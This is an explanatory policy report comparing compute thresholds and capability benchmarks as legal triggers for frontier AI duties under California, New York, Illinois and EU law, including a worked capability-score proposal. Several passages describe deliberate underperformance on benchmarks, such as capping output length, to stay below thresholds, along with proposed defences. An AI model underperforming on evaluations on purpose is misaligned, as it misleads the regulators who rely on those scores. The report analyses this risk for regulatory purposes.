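# Updated capability benchmarks as the legal trigger for frontier AI duties: benchmark lifetime, gaming and versioning

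## Background: how frontier AI laws decide whom they cover

Frontier AI laws put extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to guard against rare but very large harms. California's law, for example, concerns the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Only a few models could contribute to harm on that scale, so each law needs a rule for identifying those models and their developers. Under nearly all the laws passed so far, the extra duties begin when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model exceeds a fixed threshold.

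The alternative is to look at what a model can do. Developers already compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a law could tie its duties to those scores. But benchmarks become less useful as models improve, so the law would have to keep replacing its benchmark while companies were relying on it.

### Triggers and duties

A legal trigger is a fact about a model or developer that makes a legal duty apply. Similarly, in tax law, earning more than a certain income triggers the duty to file a return.

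California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, starts from a compute threshold, a legal trigger set as an amount of training computation. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation such as one multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand of them would need roughly a year to reach 10^26.

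A developer above that line must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, it counts as a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. It must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review the framework every year, summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

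SB 53's duties already address capability. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Whether a company has to set these thresholds depends on compute, and the company chooses them itself. Under a benchmark trigger, a capability test would determine whom the law covers, and someone other than the developer would presumably have to choose that test.

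### The lines now in law

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure, though a developer may try to rebut the presumption.

New York adopted California's wording only after amending its own law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally set a threshold of 10^26 operations and also required the computing to cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. The Act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost condition and the coverage of distilled models in favour of California's language. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a memo by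 the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois adopted California's two thresholds in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, but it imposes heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that large frontier developers must undergo annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. The law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, the EU and Californian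 triggers are in force, while those of New York and Illinois have been enacted but have not yet taken effect.

One number therefore largely determines whom these laws cover. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, in effect every major frontier developer in the world.

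Congress has not enacted its own trigger. A bipartisan House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would use the same 10^26 definition, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado notes in an August 2026 think-tank commentary, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The draft would also override, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) appeared in December, and a new Congress begins on January 3. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, officials designate models by a classified benchmark.

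### California's promise to look again

In case its threshold becomes outdated, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the latest evidence on AI every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027, and to "make recommendations about whether and how to update" the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement is in section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces. The stated aim is that "frontier model" should apply "to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

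This improves on SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, whose final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, criticised that gap. But the department can only recommend changes in its report to the Legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change the threshold.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 1, 2026, but the department seems not to have published any recommendations by early December, a few weeks before its deadline. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, commissioned advice on embedding independent auditors in laboratories, verifying companies' safety documents, building a "kill switch" and widening the definition of a critical safety incident, but not on the definition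 of a frontier model. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include baseline standards for "all AI companies". If "all" is meant literally, these standards would need no frontier trigger.

Legislators began by proposing new thresholds that still count training operations. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. A companion bill, SB 27, would limit the computing power that the biggest companies may use for AI research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which supports the bill, it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the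 past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP.

### The case against counting

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. No model on the market exceeded this threshold when the order was issued. The first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Maldonado argues that the threshold never had a strong technical basis and is losing its one advantage, which was that it covered only a handful of systems. She cites projections from the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

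That projection is a little less damaging than it looks, because it counts models, and one company may account for many of them. The heaviest duties in the state laws also depend on revenue, so a university or small firm that trains the two-hundredth such model would owe a transparency report and incident reports, but not the full framework. The revenue test leaves a gap, though, because a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells almost nothing could train the most capable model in the world and stay in the lighter tier.

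Efficiency is the more serious problem, and it has the opposite effect. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites research estimating that, for language models, this is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate has held for the three years since October 2023, there have been four doublings, and a capability that then took 10^26 FLOP would now take a sixteenth of that, or about 6 × 10^24. A model with that capability would fall below both the American and European thresholds.

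The two complaints call for opposite changes. The threshold should rise if it catches too many harmless models, but fall if dangerous capabilities require less and less compute. Heim and Koessler concede that the right direction "is not obvious". Maldonado worries mostly about a threshold that catches too much, while AB 1 would cut the threshold by a factor of ten. No single compute threshold can resolve both complaints, because one developer can produce a weak model with the same amount of compute that another uses to produce a strong one.

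Distillation widens that spread. Maldonado lists it with quantization (storing a model's parameters at lower precision) and pruning (deleting some of them) as ways to get a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. SB 53 counts computation from the original training run and later modifications, so a pruned copy of a frontier model would seem to remain a frontier model. A distilled model is harder to classify because its developer trains a separate network, and the statute does not clearly add the larger model's computation to the smaller one's total. New York's original text addressed this case, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision for the sake of uniformity.

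A count of computation that stops at the end of training also misses the computation a model uses to answer. This can be a large share for so-called reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. It is also hard to add to the count, because whoever runs the model can later let it reason for longer.

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, to write a "dynamic definition" of the frontier. CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that these laws address, consult the private sector, and update it regularly as technology advances. CAISI would also have to make the hard decisions about which tests to use, where to set the passing mark and what timetable to follow.

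### Why compute has defenders

A developer knows its compute budget before it trains a model, because the budget follows from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. A compute threshold can therefore apply earlier than any measurement of a finished model. SB 53 covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so its duties can attach while training is under way. A benchmark score comes only after training, and developers cannot reliably forecast it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that although a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, its ability to do particular tasks can jump. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

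Compute is also easy to count and, Heim and Koessler argue, hard to fake. Outsiders such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips can check the total without seeing how the model works. A developer that trains with less compute to stay under the threshold generally ends up with a less capable model, so the evasion reduces the risk. By contrast, a company can lower a test score by having its model answer badly, without losing any of the capability. This seems to be the best argument for using compute. Distillation weakens it, since a distilled model can keep the capability with less training compute. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention, which is a fair description of motives but doesn't help a regulator whose threshold no longer catches the right models.

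Heim and Koessler and the institute's article both want compute used as a first filter, and neither claims that it measures danger. Models above the threshold would get a closer look, including capability tests, and the results would determine what precautions the developer must take. Transformer's essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, gives the practical reason. In the veto, Newsom had asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The essay argues that doing this for every new model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that pose no foreseeable risk, and that the cost would burden startups most.

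The cost argument concerns evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, which take experts and time. General benchmarks in mathematics or programming cost much less, and developers already run them to advertise their models. A law could use a general benchmark score as the first filter and require the expensive evaluations only for models that score high enough. The timing objection is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that a first filter must use something measurable "easily and early in the model lifecycle", which, "at least currently", rules out capability evaluations. They also suggest combining compute with capability evaluations, so the two camps may disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A low compute threshold could identify developers early, and a capability score could later confirm that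 the duties apply or release the developer from them.

### Five tests for a trigger

The dispute suggests the following tests for any legal trigger, whatever it measures. Three of them closely resemble criteria in section 22757.14, which directs California's Department of Technology to favour definitions that a developer can apply before training or deployment, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify.

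1. Can developers know it in advance? A company should be able to tell, before it commits the money, whether the duties will apply. Compute does very well here. A score on a test that the regulator may replace next year does badly, unless the developer has fair warning of the new test and the new cut-off.

2. Can people measure it reliably? Two competent parties who look at the same model should reach the same answer. Compute is good on this point but not perfect, since no standard method of counting exists. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, on the ground that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew; SB 53 counts everything. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, they considered such details minor. That was before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning models,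 so the choice matters more now.

3. Does it resist manipulation? The cheapest way to avoid the trigger should also be a way to reduce the risk. If it is possible to change the number and leave the risk as it was, some companies will.

4. Does it keep its meaning over time? The same reading should pick out the same sort of model in three years as it does today. This is where compute fails, for the reasons above. The institute's comments on a state policy report, in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warn that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete", and a fixed benchmark score is a numerical threshold too.

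5. Can someone contest it? A developer that believes the trigger has caught it by mistake needs a way to show this, and so does an outsider who believes that a dangerous model has escaped. The EU lets a developer argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. SB 53 has no such route: a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and turned out mediocre is a frontier model all the same.

The criteria for a good legal trigger conflict. Frequently replacing the benchmark helps the trigger keep its meaning but makes it harder to predict. Keeping the questions secret protects against manipulation, but a company cannot easily dispute a result on questions it has never seen.

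### How benchmarks go wrong

A typical benchmark is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, scored by the share of correct answers. Because one benchmark covers only some abilities, a law might instead use a capability score, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into a single number. The law might also set the cut-off by naming a reference model, so that the duties apply to any model that scores at least as high.

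A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. If a test of 100 questions has three wrong answers in its key, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97. Once the leading models all score 96 or 97, a much better model can score at most one point higher, and a legal cut-off at 98 would never apply to anyone.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. If a developer trains a model on a public website that includes a chemistry test and its solutions, the model may reproduce the solutions without being able to do the chemistry. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose tasks the testers keep from developers.

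Contamination can be accidental, but incentives can also make a benchmark less reliable. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded or burdened according to it. For example, a school that the state ranks by its exam pass rate can improve its rank by discouraging weak pupils from sitting the exam, even though no pupil has learned more. AI developers have mostly had reasons to raise their scores, because high scores help sell models. A benchmark trigger would give some of them a reason for strategic underperformance, which means scoring below true ability to stay under a threshold.

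A model can get a low score without any dishonesty by its developer, because scores depend partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that a tester uses to draw out what a model can do. For example, a model may get the product of two twelve-digit numbers wrong on its own but will get it right if it can write and run a short program. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run, including fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A law that named a benchmark and a score but left elicitation to the developer would give the developer considerable influence over whether the law applied.

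## The EU AI Act and a proposed capability score

The EU AI Act uses a training compute threshold as a proxy for capability. The Act puts extra duties on providers (companies that develop models and put them on the market) of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. In the recital, lawmakers describe training compute as one approximation of capability, call their chosen figure an "initial threshold" and ask for benchmarks to supplement it. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published a detailed proposal for doing that.

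### Where the Act already mentions benchmarks

Under Article 51 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page), a model can acquire systemic-risk status and the duties that come with it in two ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The second is a Commission decision that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII (full text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*) lists seven criteria for that decision: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, reach among businesses, and the number of registered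 end-users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Read literally, the first route does not depend on compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models in the world would have high-impact capabilities, and its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. But nobody has settled which benchmarks count or what score is enough, so the provider could not be sure the duty applied. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines calls this route the "compute threshold condition", which fairly describes how it works today.

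The Commission could fill the gap without new legislation. Article 51(3) directs it to amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when technical progress makes this necessary. It would do so by delegated act, which lets it change non-essential parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can also use capability as a defence. Under Article 52 (European Commission, *Article 52*), a provider that notifies the Commission may argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that it finds insufficiently substantiated. The provider bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The provider may base its case on the model's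 capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Benchmark results are the obvious evidence. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that trails the leaders on every well-known test has a reasonable case. But without an official list of benchmarks or a passing mark, each company has to argue its case from scratch.

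Timing is also a problem, because the two-week notification period starts when the provider knows that training will cross the threshold, which Orrick points out can be before training is complete. The provider is supposed to submit its arguments with the notification, when there may be no finished model to test. An official capability score would make those arguments easier to settle, but it could not be measured any earlier.

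### The threshold has not moved

As of early December 2026, the Commission seems not to have changed the 10^25 figure. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline attributes to problems such as missing technical standards. But the consolidated text of Article 51 shows no amendment.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from earlier in the year listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities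 for 2026 and put systemic-risk criteria among the items it had "de-prioritised". If those criteria are the ones in Annex XIII, as seems likely, the Commission ranked revising the compute figure above developing the alternative to it. The delay has mattered more since August 2, when the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

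### Choosing the benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) presents the most developed alternative, a capability score with a threshold set by a reference model. It is one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre published to inform the Act's implementation, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

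They suggest that a multidisciplinary expert group could help choose the benchmarks, using the following criteria:

- The field should generally accept the benchmark. Signs of this include more than 100 citations and regular use in companies' own comparisons.
- It should measure general ability, or add a skill that the other benchmarks miss.
- It must not be saturated.
- It must be public, at least if providers are to run it themselves.
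- It must be affordable. As a rough guide, a run should cost no more than $1,000, and one skilled person should be able to set it up and finish it within three days.

A benchmark counts as saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of its ceiling. The ceiling is normally 100%, but the regulator may lower it if the answer key contains errors.

That discretion is essential. The proposal includes HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, on which the three best results among the models tested were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. None is within a point of 100%, so HumanEval passes, yet Hobbhahn and colleagues think it plausible that the benchmark no longer meaningfully separates frontier models. A regulator that applied the rule mechanically would retire benchmarks too late. If it lowered the ceiling to allow for faulty questions, it would have to defend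 its estimate of how many there are.

The benchmarks must be public so that providers can test themselves, but publishing the questions risks contamination. The proposal lets the regulator keep hidden test sets in reserve, or offer hidden benchmarks through an interface that returns results without revealing the questions.

Besides HumanEval, the suggested basket contains MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question instead of four; GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can each take a human expert more than 30 minutes; and the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. It also includes parts of two benchmarks for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. These are MLE-Bench, for machine-learning engineering, and SWE-bench Verified, for repairs to real software. OpenAI declared SWE-bench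 Verified no longer useful in February 2026, four months after the proposal came out. The worked example leaves out both agent benchmarks, so it does not test the kind of ability that has since become most important.

### From four results to one number

Hobbhahn and colleagues weight the benchmarks using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising correlated measurements. Each model is represented as a point in space, with one coordinate for each benchmark. The method finds the line along which the points are most spread out, and a model's position along that line is its score. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the experts interpret this line as general capability.

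The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a wide range of models on every benchmark and put the results in a table. The example has 33 models and four benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, subtract the average result and divide by a measure of how widely the results vary. This stops a benchmark from dominating merely because its results are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a coefficient. Multiply each adjusted result by its coefficient and add up the products.
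4. Fold the averages and the spreads into fixed weights and a constant, so that anyone can calculate the score of a new model from its raw results.

With results written as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues obtain is:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G the result on GPQA-diamond, L the result on level 5 of MATH and H the result on HumanEval.

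The average of the 33 models is a score of zero, and perfect marks give 4.90. The weights look unequal mainly because results vary less on some benchmarks than on others. After step 2, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total.

For illustration, the experts chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. Its four results contribute 1.91, 1.44, 1.09 and 1.79, which add up to 6.23. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Any model with a score of at least 0.99 would then have high-impact capabilities, and nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o itself. These are the results for some of the models, as of February 2025:

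| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| o1-mini | 73.9% | 59.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% | 2.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.4% | 53.5% | 61.4% | 82.3% | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
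| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

The single score reflects only the first component, which accounts for 69% of the variation among the models, and omits the second, which accounts for another 18%. A model that is exceptional at programming and mediocre elsewhere can therefore get the same score as an all-rounder, although the two may pose quite different risks.

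The experts also offer a simpler version, which puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%. The experts expect this version to lose very little accuracy and recommend it if the regulator wants the simplest reasonable method. It looks like the better choice for a law, because a company can check an average quickly and a court can understand it without an expert witness on principal components.

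### Why DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 when it came out in January 2025, ranks 31st of the 33 models. It repeatedly ran out of tokens (units of text) before submitting an answer. It scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score about 25%.

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their elicitation of this model was broken, and they present the exercise as a proof of concept that a real implementation would have to improve on. Even so, three experts scored one of the world's leading models 3.65 points below the legal threshold, though they had no reason to understate its ability. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could get the same result by setting a short output limit.

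The proposal asks the regulator to prescribe how to run each benchmark. For the four in the example, the model would reason before answering, see no worked examples and run at a standard setting for randomness. MMLU-Pro would be run once, and the scores on the others would be averaged over three runs. But the proposed settings don't include a minimum token allowance, which DeepSeek-R1 lacked. A regulator could add one, and could also require an explanation whenever a model scores below the rate for guessing. A new kind of model may still need something else that the protocol doesn't mention.

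Errors in one model's row also affect other models' scores, because the averages and weights are calculated from the whole table. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on the hardest level of MATH, slightly above o1-preview, and at 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. The 73.3% figure is presumably an error or one of the few missing entries that the experts filled in by statistical estimate. If the score had legal force, a company close to the threshold could reasonably challenge its competitors' results.

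### The cheapest way under the line

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, scores 0.34 above GPT-4o. Each percentage point on GPQA-diamond adds 0.0327 to the score, so the model would fall below the line if it answered about 21 fewer of the benchmark's 198 questions correctly, which would lower its result from 53.5% to just under 43%.

An even smaller drop would be enough under another part of the proposal. To spare weaker models the full set of tests, the experts suggest testing in tiers, with cut-offs that they describe as illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is released at once. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%, and only those that pass go on to the other benchmarks and the combined score. (The wording leaves unclear whether a model must miss both cut-offs to be released, or only one.)

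With these tiers, Gemini 1.5 Flash needs to lose only about three and a half points on MMLU-Pro. The effect is larger for stronger models. o1-mini, the third-best model in the table, would have to lose 59 points on MMLU-Pro to fall below GPT-4o's combined score, but a loss of nine points would end its assessment at the first tier. Tiers make sense for the agent benchmarks, which cost the most to run. The other four benchmarks are cheap enough for every provider to run them all, which would let the regulator apply the formula without one low result deciding the outcome.

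Hobbhahn and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance by providers and propose several defences. They would ban providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their results, and the regulator would look for violations through statistical analysis and whistleblowers. If the regulator got substantially better results with the methods a provider says it used, the regulator's results would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage low scores, since customers would take these as a sign of a poor model.

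The reputational argument seems weak because a provider can advertise the results it gets with its best prompts and tools, which customers will look at, while sending the regulator a lower score from the prescribed procedure. A model just above the threshold, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, also wouldn't lose many customers over a few points on one test. The right to override a provider's results is the strongest of these measures, but it depends on the regulator running the tests itself. It also needs to go further than the proposal does, because if a provider honestly reports that it used a short output limit, a regulator that repeats the same method will get the same low score.

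So far the EU relies heavily on what providers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify both compute use and evaluation results. A capability score would make verifying evaluation results much more urgent.

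### How robust is the ranking?

To test their method, the experts altered the data and compared the new ranking with the original. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed. It ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The agreement was high. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.97. Removing any one benchmark gave a tau of 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. When the experts calculated the weights without 20 of the 33 models, tau averaged 0.98. They conclude that the method is robust enough "for all practical intents and purposes", though they call the analysis preliminary.

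The results show that the exact weights should matter little to the regulator. The benchmarks mostly rank the models in the same order, so almost any sensible weighting produces a similar ranking. But the legal duties depend on which models are above the threshold, and tau is a poor measure of that. It is calculated from all 528 pairs of the 33 models, and most of those pairs have no bearing on the threshold. If Mistral Large and GPT-4o swapped places and nothing else changed, tau would still be 0.996, but Mistral Large would take on the full set of legal duties.

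Based on the published figures, errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark would give the combined score a standard deviation of about 0.13. Mistral Large is only 0.05 below GPT-4o, so if the threshold stays at 0.99, errors of that size would put Mistral Large above it about a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, would fall below the threshold nearly a fifth of the time. Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond alone would bring Mistral Large under the law.

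Removing a benchmark also changes the legal result. Suppose the regulator retires one of the four, leaves the other weights alone and uses GPT-4o's recalculated score as the new threshold. Removing either GPQA-diamond or HumanEval moves Mistral Large above the threshold, while removing MATH level 5 drops Qwen2.5-72B below it. If the regulator removes MMLU-Pro, which the experts thought might already be almost saturated, Mistral Large and OpenAI's smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini both overtake GPT-4o.

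Any threshold produces close cases, including one based on compute. But a developer can plan to stay clear of a compute threshold, whereas a test result depends partly on luck. The regulator could set a margin around the score threshold and, for results within it, repeat the tests or look at other evidence before deciding. The size of the margin should be based on the measured error in the score rather than the stability of the whole ranking.

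### Updates every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. New benchmarks would replace saturated ones in the basket. If providers run the tests themselves, the regulator would publish any changes to the instructions, ideally with software that implements them.

This pace suits the technology but is too fast for the legal procedure. Under Article 97 of the Act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by another three. If a delegated act named the benchmarks, the next update could be due by the time the act took effect. The Commission would probably need to fix the method in the delegated act and leave the choice of benchmarks to a faster process, which would give more power to whoever runs that process.

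Scores from before and after an update also can't be compared directly. Changing the benchmarks, or even the models in the table, changes the averages and weights, so 0.99 in one edition does not mean the same as 0.99 in the next. Naming a reference model helps, because the regulator can run that model on the new tests and use its score as the threshold. This works only while the regulator has access to the model, and keeping the threshold equivalent across different tests is a separate statistical problem.

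### A threshold that moves with the frontier

The EU may not want a fixed threshold. An absolute threshold applies to any model that reaches a set level of capability, however many others have reached it, while a relative threshold applies to models close to the best available. Article 3(64) is relative, because it compares a model with "the most advanced" models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, likewise refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" and says that which models count as having systemic risk may change as the state of the art evolves.

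The proposal follows this definition. Its threshold would rise as the leading models improve, and models that fell below the new threshold could lose their status. GPT-4o was an arbitrary choice of reference model, and the experts note that by July 2025 o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Neither is among the 33 models, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, is. If it replaced GPT-4o as the reference, the number of models above the threshold would fall from nine to two. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four others would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, although their actual capabilities would not have changed.

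There is a case for releasing older models from these duties. People understand the dangers of the newest models least, so scrutiny is most useful there. The European Commission also mentions "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". Once a capability has been widespread for a year without serious harm, companies and governments have had time to prepare for it, and some feared dangers will have turned out to be exaggerated. A relative threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, whereas a fixed one would eventually cover almost every developer.

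The argument works better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Better models can help defenders find and repair software flaws, which makes an older model less useful to an attacker, but they do much less to protect people from a pathogen. A model that can guide an amateur through the hard steps of making a biological weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better one. A relative threshold could exempt that model even though it was just as dangerous as before. If the whole field advanced quickly, models could also become far more dangerous without the law covering any more of them.

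It is also harder on developers in one respect, because a company can estimate its own model's score but cannot know how good its competitors' models will be. The company therefore cannot tell in advance whether the duties will apply or for how long. Leaving the regime may not be simple either. If the Commission has individually designated a model, Article 52 lets the provider request reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision. The article sets out no such procedure for a model covered through the presumption, although the Commission must keep its public list of systemic-risk models up to date.

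A law could combine a relative threshold with a fixed one. A relative score would bring new frontier models under the law, and a model would leave its scope only after tests showed that its dangerous capabilities were below a fixed level. Part of this idea appears in a companion study. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that high capability is not the same as high risk and that a model behind the frontier can still help with a cyberattack or a weapon. It proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful outputs and behaviour, but acknowledges that these are less mature than capability benchmarks.

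To limit the cost, Vanschoren would reserve the more rigorous safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. If that threshold is itself relative to the frontier, a model that had fallen behind would be exempt from the tests that could show it was still dangerous, unless its provider intended it for a high-risk use.

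## The US order that designates models by a classified benchmark

The EU proposal relies on public tests that companies can run on their own models, but the United States has chosen a secret one. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which would presumably include finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for early access, which the developer is formally free to refuse.

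### What section 3 provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to complete two tasks.

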